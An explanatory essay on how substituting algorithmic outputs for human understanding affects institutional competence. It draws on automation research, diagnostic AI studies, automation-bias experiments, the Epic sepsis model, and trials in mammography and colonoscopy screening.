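# Using algorithms in place of human understanding, and what it does to institutional competence

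## What it means to use an algorithm's answer in place of understanding

Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies now decide many cases with automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines a decision using fixed rules, a statistical model or AI. Often the employee who signs the decision could not have worked out the answer and cannot explain it. For example, a claims officer at a health insurer might receive a hospital's bill for a patient's second week of rehabilitation, with a recommendation to refuse payment. She has no medical training and did not build the model, and her screen shows a score but no reasons. She confirms the refusal, and the insurer sends a letter. When the patient calls to ask why, she can only repeat what the letter says.

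*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey, describes an arrangement much like the invented officer's. When an insurer uses an AI filter to pick which medical bills it pays, they write, the patient probably learns only that the cost of care has gone up, not whether there was a good reason.

Someone who understands a decision can say why the answer is right, what would change it, and when it is likely to be wrong. The officer can do none of this. Her office instead uses the software's output as a proxy, a stand-in for anyone's understanding of this patient's case. According to the editorial *Beyond the tool view of AI*, an AI system's output is a claim about what is likely, optimal or true, drawn from patterns in data, whereas a professional's claim draws on experience.

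Using an algorithm's answer in place of understanding can be reasonable. A doctor relies on a blood count without knowing how the machine counts the cells, and if an algorithm is right more often than the people it replaces, that may be reason enough to rely on it. The worry is about institutional competence, which is an organisation's ability to do its task, explain its decisions, notice errors and carry on when a tool fails. An insurer with accurate software may do its task very well and still be bad at the other three.

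Ignorance also differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The officer would have shown automation bias if she had read a surgeon's note in the file that contradicted the score and confirmed the refusal anyway, but she had no other evidence to compare with the score. Ignorance can arise even when people can read the model. Many systems run on business rules, the written conditions that software applies to a case and that should reflect law and policy. An agency can lose track of these rules if the only people who knew how they followed from the statute were the contractors who coded them.

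### Skill, shared knowledge and authority

An institution that uses an algorithm's answer in place of understanding can lose its people's skill, their shared knowledge, or the authority to correct a decision, and it can lose any one of these without losing the others.

Skill erosion is the loss of a skill, or the failure to develop it, because a machine does the task. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text and other material on request), Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) note that some researchers call it "deskilling" when a veteran loses a skill and "never-skilling" when a trainee never gets the practice to develop it. The relevant measure in both cases is unassisted performance, which is how well people do the task without the tool, before or after a period of using it. Results with the tool are a poor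 guide to unassisted performance.

Shared knowledge includes routines, records and the habit of passing things on, as well as what individual employees know. For Riva and colleagues, one sign of it is that a solution stays in use after the staff who found it have left. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) distinguishes institutional memory, which is knowing how a system came to be as it is and why it works that way, from tacit knowledge, which is practical knowledge people pick up by taking part and seldom write down. An office full of experts can be losing both if it has stopped hiring the juniors who would have learned from them.

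Staff can lose the authority to override an algorithm without losing any of their knowledge. An override is a person's power to replace the algorithm's decision with their own, and management can abolish it with one change to a procedure. Hartzog and Silbey describe how Stanislav Petrov saw a nuclear early-warning system report American missiles and disobeyed orders by not passing the alarm to his superiors. The alarm was a system error. Petrov had no permission to act on his judgement, and an institution whose staff must disobey to get the right answer is in a poor position, however good they are.

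Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are more hopeful. They think a bureaucracy can adopt AI and even gain legitimacy by doing so, but their conditions include clear lines of human accountability and people who can verify that an output is correct and appropriate. It is hard to see how anyone could fairly be held accountable for a decision they had no power to change.

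### The erosion argument

The argument that relying on algorithms erodes competence has three steps: checking an answer takes understanding, understanding fades without practice, and the loss stays hidden as long as the outputs look right.

The classic source on human monitoring of automation is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks, where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over. The operator has to know what correct behaviour would be, and where the right values change during a batch, this takes special training or special displays. A worse difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well,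 which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its steps as it takes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decision in the first place, it is not clear what standard to use.

Operators also lose skill without practice. Their fine sense of timing deteriorates, and so does their knowledge of the process, because people readily recall only what they use often, and because this kind of knowledge grows only through using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace it. An expert who has since spent his time watching a screen may therefore be a beginner again when he has to take over, and he will have to do so when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual.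 Bainbridge wrote that the people who monitored the automated plants of her day were former manual operators "riding on their skills", and she reported a concern that their successors would not have those skills.

Failures can go unnoticed because automatic control can "camouflage" them, compensating for a drift so that the trend does not show until it is past controlling. People also struggle to monitor a display where very little happens. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not do so effectively for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is closely related to automation bias, except that a person with automation bias still looks before deferring to the system, while Bainbridge's operator has stopped looking.

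The argument may apply more strongly to an office than to a plant. People eventually notice when a plant runs out of control, but a claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses may simply give up. An essay in Social Europe on AI in government makes a similar distinction. It treats AI as safe for forecasts that people check against reality every day, but unsafe for drafting the options in a minister's brief, where no later facts will correct the wording. It also suggests why institutions might lose competence faster than individuals. A person can feel that he is relying too much on a tool. In an institution, the savings appear in the budget at once, a later manager has to deal with the lost capacity, and nobody is responsible for asking whether the office could still function without the system in five years.

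Rohde, who writes mainly about software firms, calls the hidden stage "capability masking". Managers see plausible output, conclude that the machine has replaced the human ability to produce it, and hire fewer people. That ability erodes later, as checking work piles up and the apprentices who would have learned the trade are never hired.

The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises an article in which Dirk Lindebaum and three co-authors make a narrower claim, about managers. They use the term "epistemic de-skilling" for a gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities in people who hand too much of their thinking to generative AI, and they expect it mostly where managers are under intense time pressure. They expect AI to strengthen judgement where managers must justify their decisions to others, because gaps in the AI's explanations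 push managers to work out the reasons themselves. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement, but it could be tested by comparing how the same tool affects managers' judgement in the two settings.

Hartzog and Silbey allow no such exception. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they use "institutions" to mean the norms of whole fields, such as law or journalism, so their claim extends well beyond any single agency. When AI takes over a post, they argue, one employee no longer teaches the job to the next. They also argue that AI does harm even when it is right, because the people around it become less skilled and less valued. When it is wrong, somebody elsewhere has to make up for the failure.

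In an abstract that Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to be, and that real ones fall well short. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, finds the objection somewhat beside the point. He reads Perlman as asking for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Hartzog and Silbey as asking for the precaution that people reserve for catastrophic and irreversible losses. Perlman seems right that the comparison has to be with actual agencies, which made plenty of mistakes when they worked by hand. But comparing error rates on the day the software arrives would miss the erosion argument, which is about what happens afterwards.

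A fair amount of evidence supports the middle step, though nearly all of it is about individuals over short periods. Riva and colleagues report a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted use of an AI tutor raised grades on practice problems by 48%. Once the researchers took the tutor away, those students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. By contrast, customer-support agents in one large company kept part of their productivity gains during outages of their AI assistant, so they had evidently learned something from it. The evidence on whole organisations is thin, and Riva and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the effects there from studies of individuals.

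### An example with 10,000 decisions

Invented numbers help to show when erosion would matter. An agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its staff, working alone, get 1,200 of them wrong. It buys a tool that gets 500 wrong and keeps the staff on as reviewers. Reviewers who catch 60% of the tool's errors let 200 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let 400 through. Both results are far better than 1,200, so a manager who looked only at results might decide that good reviewers were not worth the money.

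Now suppose the tool degrades, perhaps because the law changed or different people started applying, and it gets 1,500 wrong.

| | Tool gets 500 wrong | Tool gets 1,500 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 60% | 200 errors remain | 600 errors remain |
| Reviewers catch 20% | 400 errors remain | 1,200 errors remain |

The weak reviewers now leave 1,200 errors, as many as the agency made without the tool. The strong ones leave 600, and the tool would have to get 3,000 cases wrong before they left 1,200. The agency with weak reviewers may be worse off than this comparison suggests, because the figure of 1,200 errors without the tool dates from before the tool was introduced. If the staff have lost skill since then, switching the tool off would leave more errors than that. Remedies such as regular practice without the tool are meant to protect both the reviewers' catch rate and their unassisted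 performance.

The decline could also be hard to see. An agency might sensibly count how often its reviewers correct the tool. Strong reviewers who catch 60% of the good tool's 500 errors make 300 corrections, and so do weak reviewers who catch 20% of the bad tool's 1,500 errors. If the reviewers lose their skill while the tool gets worse, the count could stay at 300 while the errors that reach the public rise from 200 to 1,200.

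These sums ignore correct answers that reviewers wrongly overrule, and knowing when to leave the machine's answer alone is also part of understanding. The good tool gets 9,500 cases right. If the strong reviewers mistakenly overrule 2% of those, they add 190 errors, against the 300 they remove. At a little over 3%, they would add more errors than they remove.

### Whether the AI understands

None of this depends on whether the AI understands anything. Suppose the insurer's software could give a sound account of why the patient did not need a second week of rehabilitation. The claims officer would still have to tell a sound account from a merely fluent one, and the insurer would still need someone with the power to act on the difference, and a way to keep handling claims if the vendor closed down. A printed table of rates understands nothing, yet an office can use one competently if its staff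 know where the figures came from and when they are misleading. Riva and colleagues think it matters little whether knowledge sits in people or in software, and that what matters is how far the organisation can access it, control it, verify it and pass it on.

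## Medical diagnosis: when the machine is more accurate than the doctor

The case for accepting accurate answers in place of understanding is strongest in medicine. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, patients are better off when it is right, and few would choose a less accurate one because their doctor could explain it. If an algorithm names the correct disease twice as often as a physician does, a hospital that insists on the physician's own understanding harms some of its patients.

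### Formulas against experts

The argument is much older than today's AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people with those a clerk could make by putting the same facts into a formula. He collected about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would do well in training or who would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

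A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that such models often predicted better than experts, even when the weights were all equal or were random but had the correct sign. He argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula because it costs less.

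Meehl allowed one exception to following the formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you know to ignore it because you understand why people do or don't go to the cinema. But in 1989, Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find such exceptions far too often, and would do better not to overrule it.

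But these formulas were short. Researchers had chosen the variables, and anyone could check the arithmetic by hand and see which fact had decided the result. The studies show that an expert's judgement of the individual case often adds little, but not that an institution can manage when nobody understands the formula.

### Reliability without an explanation

Some philosophers defend that further step. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. People trust their eyesight because it is usually right, even if they can't explain how it works. *Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applies the idea to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow, and calls the result computational reliabilism.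 Evidence that a program is reliable can come from tests of its code and results, checks that the results hold when the assumptions change, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that a rule favouring explainable systems over more accurate ones could harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled account of why it works. Experience and trials justified both, whereas theories about mechanisms have often misled medicine. London adds that doctors should use a system only for a particular task on which it has been thoroughly tested.

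The comparison with aspirin is persuasive up to a point, but a model's accuracy depends on its input continuing to resemble its training data. A change in a hospital's record-keeping software can make a model less accurate, while an aspirin tablet stays the same. A test of a model can therefore go out of date in a way that a drug trial mostly does not. Durán and Formanek also count expert knowledge among their grounds for trust. They defend relying on a process that one cannot follow step by step, which is a weaker claim than saying an institution can do without experts.

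### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published striking evidence in *Science* that a machine can diagnose more accurately than doctors, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes five roles: one doctor ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for mistakes.

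"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals findings only on request. If asked for a test that the real doctors never ran, it makes up a result that fits the case, because in early trials the reply "not available" had signaled to people that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from one to five against the published answer, using criteria written by physicians. A four counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis.

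On these cases MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. According to a Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), doctors without reference materials got 22% right, and those who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36%. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the earlier version for comparing the AI with only 21 generalists who had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The later comparison partly answers this criticism, because doctors given reference materials scored 14 points higher but remained far behind the AI. It still included no specialists or teams of doctors, who normally handle such cases, as the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026)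 points out. The emergency result is probably more important for hospitals, because generalists do see those patients and the system outscored the generalists by 33 points.

AI has also done well on real patient records, which are messier than simulated cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, against 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller than in Microsoft's simulations. The model also relied on notes that doctors and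 nurses had written, so the hospital still needed people who knew what to look for and record. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at the same hospital.

### Doctors who use the model

A hospital that accepts these results might still prefer to give the AI to its doctors and let them decide. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 American physicians and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the whole answer, so the scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not the percentage of correct diagnoses.

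Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may simply have used GPT-4 badly. The researchers had refined their own instructions to it before testing it alone, while the doctors made up theirs as they went along, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month or had never used one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests another explanation. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If she can't tell when the model is right, its greater accuracy doesn't help her much. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the trial did not test it. Bainbridge made a similar point about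 plant operators who had to supervise a computer that did the job better than they did.

A newer trial suggests that part of the problem lay in how the doctors used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians follow a set procedure with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. The others wrote down their own answer before receiving the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two, and they averaged 82%. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%. Among those who answered first, marks for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

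So doctors can benefit from an AI that is better than they are, at least when the procedure is well designed. But the AI alone scored 87% according to the detailed results and 90% according to the summary, which was not statistically significantly different from the clinicians' scores, and the trial gave no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI. The AI's second opinion may also not have been fully independent. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but saw signs in the transcripts that it had not.

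Judged on accuracy alone, the doctor could now be the weak part of the arrangement, as Meehl's experts were when they overruled the formula. Goh and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their trial, because clinicians had already picked out and summarised the facts in the written cases. The warning is fair, but it applies less to Microsoft's later study, where the AI had to ask for the facts itself.

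### When the advice is wrong

All of these comparisons average over the machine's right and wrong answers. The main reason to keep a doctor in charge is that she might catch the wrong ones, and a trial in Pakistan tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

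Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The second average includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the physicians in the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones, some 23 points lower. These physicians did not have to consult the AI, and they had recently spent 20 hours learning about its weaknesses.

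Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the course was useless, since untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

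Explanations do not seem to reliably protect doctors from an AI's mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading AI answer often failed to improve their own diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. They tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, so some may have sensed a problem but been unable to correct it. The estimates are too imprecise to show the size of the effect. A more promising approach, tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave doctors with AI training an accuracy rating for each recommendation, drawn from three other models. This raised their scores by 7.6 points.

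Some evidence points the other way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians believed it came from a human expert or an algorithm. A hospital where junior doctors defer to a consultant has the same weakness. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's report. The doctors who received it had evidently not copied it wholesale, though the notes would also look alike if they had mostly ignored it.

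### The sepsis model

A system that goes wrong in a working hospital is much harder to study than errors planted in half of the cases. Sánchez reviews the failure of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone independent had evaluated it. Outside researchers later compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

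The area under the curve is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Together with the model's false-alarm rate, these figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of those and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms.

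Nobody noticed that the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse sees one alert at a time, and she expects false alarms from any warning system that errs on the side of caution. A missed case produces no alert. When a patient develops sepsis without one, the staff treat the sepsis and have no particular reason to think about the software. Somebody has to collect the cases to find out how many it missed.

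Reliabilism justifies relying on a process only if the process is reliable, and the hospitals had no independent evidence that this one was, so the failure does not refute reliabilism. It does show how easily an institution can rely on a model without getting that evidence. The failure isn't evidence that a good model got worse, because a single evaluation in one health system can't show whether the model had ever worked better there.

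### Who would notice a decline

Errors may be harder to catch in a system that starts out accurate, because its record gives people good reason to discount complaints. In Microsoft's figures for the very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. If we assume for simplicity that the two make their mistakes independently, then in 1,000 cases the AI would be right and the doctor wrong about 531 times, and the reverse would be true about 61 times. So a doctor who disagrees with the AI should usually assume that she is mistaken.

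Suppose the AI's accuracy now falls to 60%. The AI is right and the doctor wrong 384 times, and the reverse happens 144 times. When they disagree, the AI is still more likely to be right, so a sensible doctor keeps deferring to it. But the number of patients the AI misdiagnoses and she could have diagnosed correctly has more than doubled. She will not find this out from her own patients, many of whom she never sees again.

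An outcome audit could detect a decline in the AI's accuracy. The auditor takes a sample of past cases, compares the AI's answers with what turned out to be wrong with the patients, and tracks the error rate over time. The auditor doesn't need to know how the AI reached its answers. By a standard calculation, about 140 cases with a settled diagnosis give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, and a large hospital could collect that many fairly quickly. Such audits are the best reply that a defender of black-box medicine has to the sepsis failure. The researchers who exposed the sepsis model did so by counting outcomes, without understanding each patient's case at the bedside.

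However, average accuracy can hide a failure on one disease. Suppose a disease accounts for 2% of cases, and the AI goes from diagnosing it correctly 80% of the time to never recognising it. Overall accuracy drops only from 80% to 78.4%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 5,000 cases. An auditor who checked that disease separately could detect the failure from ten patients, all misdiagnosed. But someone has to think of checking it, perhaps because she knows that a new strain or laboratory test has changed how the disease appears in the records.

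The audit also needs a source of correct answers that is independent of the AI. If doctors copy the AI's diagnosis into the patient's record and the auditor treats the record as the truth, the AI will appear nearly perfect. A biopsy or the later course of the illness can settle some cases, but a clinician has to decide the others. Even the scores in Microsoft's study depended on medical knowledge, because doctors wrote the marking criteria and, in the earlier version, checked the automated grader by marking 112 diagnoses themselves.

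A harder problem arises when the recorded outcomes are misleading. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. An audit against recorded deaths would have confirmed the pattern, but doctors could see that it would be dangerous to send these patients home as low-risk. A useful sepsis alert would create a similar problem, since prompt treatment might prevent the outcome that would have proved the alert right.

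An auditor can also measure the wrong thing. Sánchez describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using data on 49,618 patients. The algorithm used past spending as a proxy for illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, it selected too few Black patients. It predicted spending as it was trained to, so an audit of those predictions would have found little wrong. When the researchers simulated the same selection with a direct measure of illness, the Black share of the patients chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

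Outcome audits could replace much of the understanding that hospitals now expect from every doctor, but some clinicians would still have to understand the cases well enough to decide what counts as a correct answer and where to look for problems. There could be far fewer of these clinicians, and they wouldn't need to work at the bedside. Hospitals would have to employ them deliberately, because daily work would no longer give doctors that understanding.

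The hospital would also have to decide what to do if an audit found that the system had become less accurate. If accuracy on emergency cases fell from 80% to 60%, keeping the system would still be better than going back to doctors who are right 47% of the time. Below 47%, the hospital should switch it off, provided its doctors are still as accurate as they were before they had it. Some early evidence on whether doctors keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, where they have worked with AI and then without it.

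## Cancer screening: mammograms and colonoscopies read with AI

Cancer screening is a narrower task than open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist searches a breast X-ray for signs of a tumour, and an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Software can mark suspicious spots for them to check. Thousands of people have the same examination, and a laboratory can confirm much of what the doctors find. Researchers can therefore measure how well doctors do with the software, with software that is wrong, and without software.

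### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of the work by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

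In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or below, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software's marks on suspicious spots stayed hidden until they had done their own reading. They were told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the software had raised an obvious false alarm.

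| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

So the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and almost no extra women went through needless tests.

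The last row comes from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The radiologist overlooked some of these tumours on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. A screening method that finds many harmless tumours but misses dangerous ones would have a high detection rate and many interval cancers.

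The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that it was at most 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. This is good evidence that screening with AI isn't much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI is better.

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same number of tumours, yet the AI group had about 65 more diagnosed by the end of the follow-up. Chance may explain some of them. Others are probably slow-growing tumours that standard screening would find in a later round. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have troubled the woman if left undetected. The tumour types don't show how many cancers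 belong to each category. The largest increase was in grade I invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly (100 with AI against 67 without), but triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, also increased (16 against 6).

In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra tumours as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel may well be right, but as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

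The result depended a good deal on the radiologists' judgement. The software put 655 women in its highest risk category, and the radiologists recalled only 39% of them, even though their instructions favoured recall. Recalling the other 400 or so would have increased the number of recalls in the AI group by more than a third. The ability to look at a spot the software has flagged and explain why it is harmless is the kind of understanding an institution might lose.

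The trial can't show whether the radiologists were losing their ability to read mammograms without AI. It didn't compare their unassisted performance before and after, and all of them kept practising without the tool, because they rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or in the standard way. That practice was useful when the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, because the clinics could give those women the standard reading. Radiologists in a programme that moved entirely to AI would lose this regular practice and read far fewer mammograms.

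### When the software is wrong

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more among all participants. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because the radiologists got used to the software, and perhaps trusted it more as further tests confirmed its warnings. Greater trust helps radiologists find cancers as long as the software is right.

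Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists perform when an AI system gives them wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

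The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. The 11 beginners had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, and the most experienced group for an average of more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

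Experience made a clear difference only when the tool's suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with a properly working tool would have seen beginners score 80% and veterans 82%, and might have concluded that they were equally good. In the test set of 40, the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. At the rates above, the veterans would have got about 71% right and the beginners about 62%, worse than the software they were supposed to be checking.

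The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, no patient was at risk, and an incorrect BI-RADS rating isn't always a missed cancer. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without one.

A smaller experiment with brain scans did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated the scans where the AI reported false findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. The most experienced stayed at 19, so the false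 findings did not sway them on this measure, though 30 readings per group is very few.

MASAI's design partly protected against this problem, since the radiologists finished their own reading before they saw the marks. But the researchers also wanted the risk scores to influence radiologists, so that they would look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It helps on average, because low scores are usually right. But when the software gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, her mammogram gets one reader instead of two, and that reader expects to find nothing.

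The overall results were good, and they already include such cases. The main exception to the general increase in detection was invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the software did not tend to give lobular cancers low scores.

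### When the software is switched off

The best-known evidence on doctors who lose access to AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the examination to look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software draws a box around possible growths on the screen, and in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate from 40% to 55%.

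*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software was on some days and off others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on software-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

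Before the software was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

A lapse in attention is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because the doctors had decades of practice and had used the tool only part of the time for three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but it matters to the hospital because attention might recover within days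 of removing the tool, while a lost skill would take much longer to rebuild.

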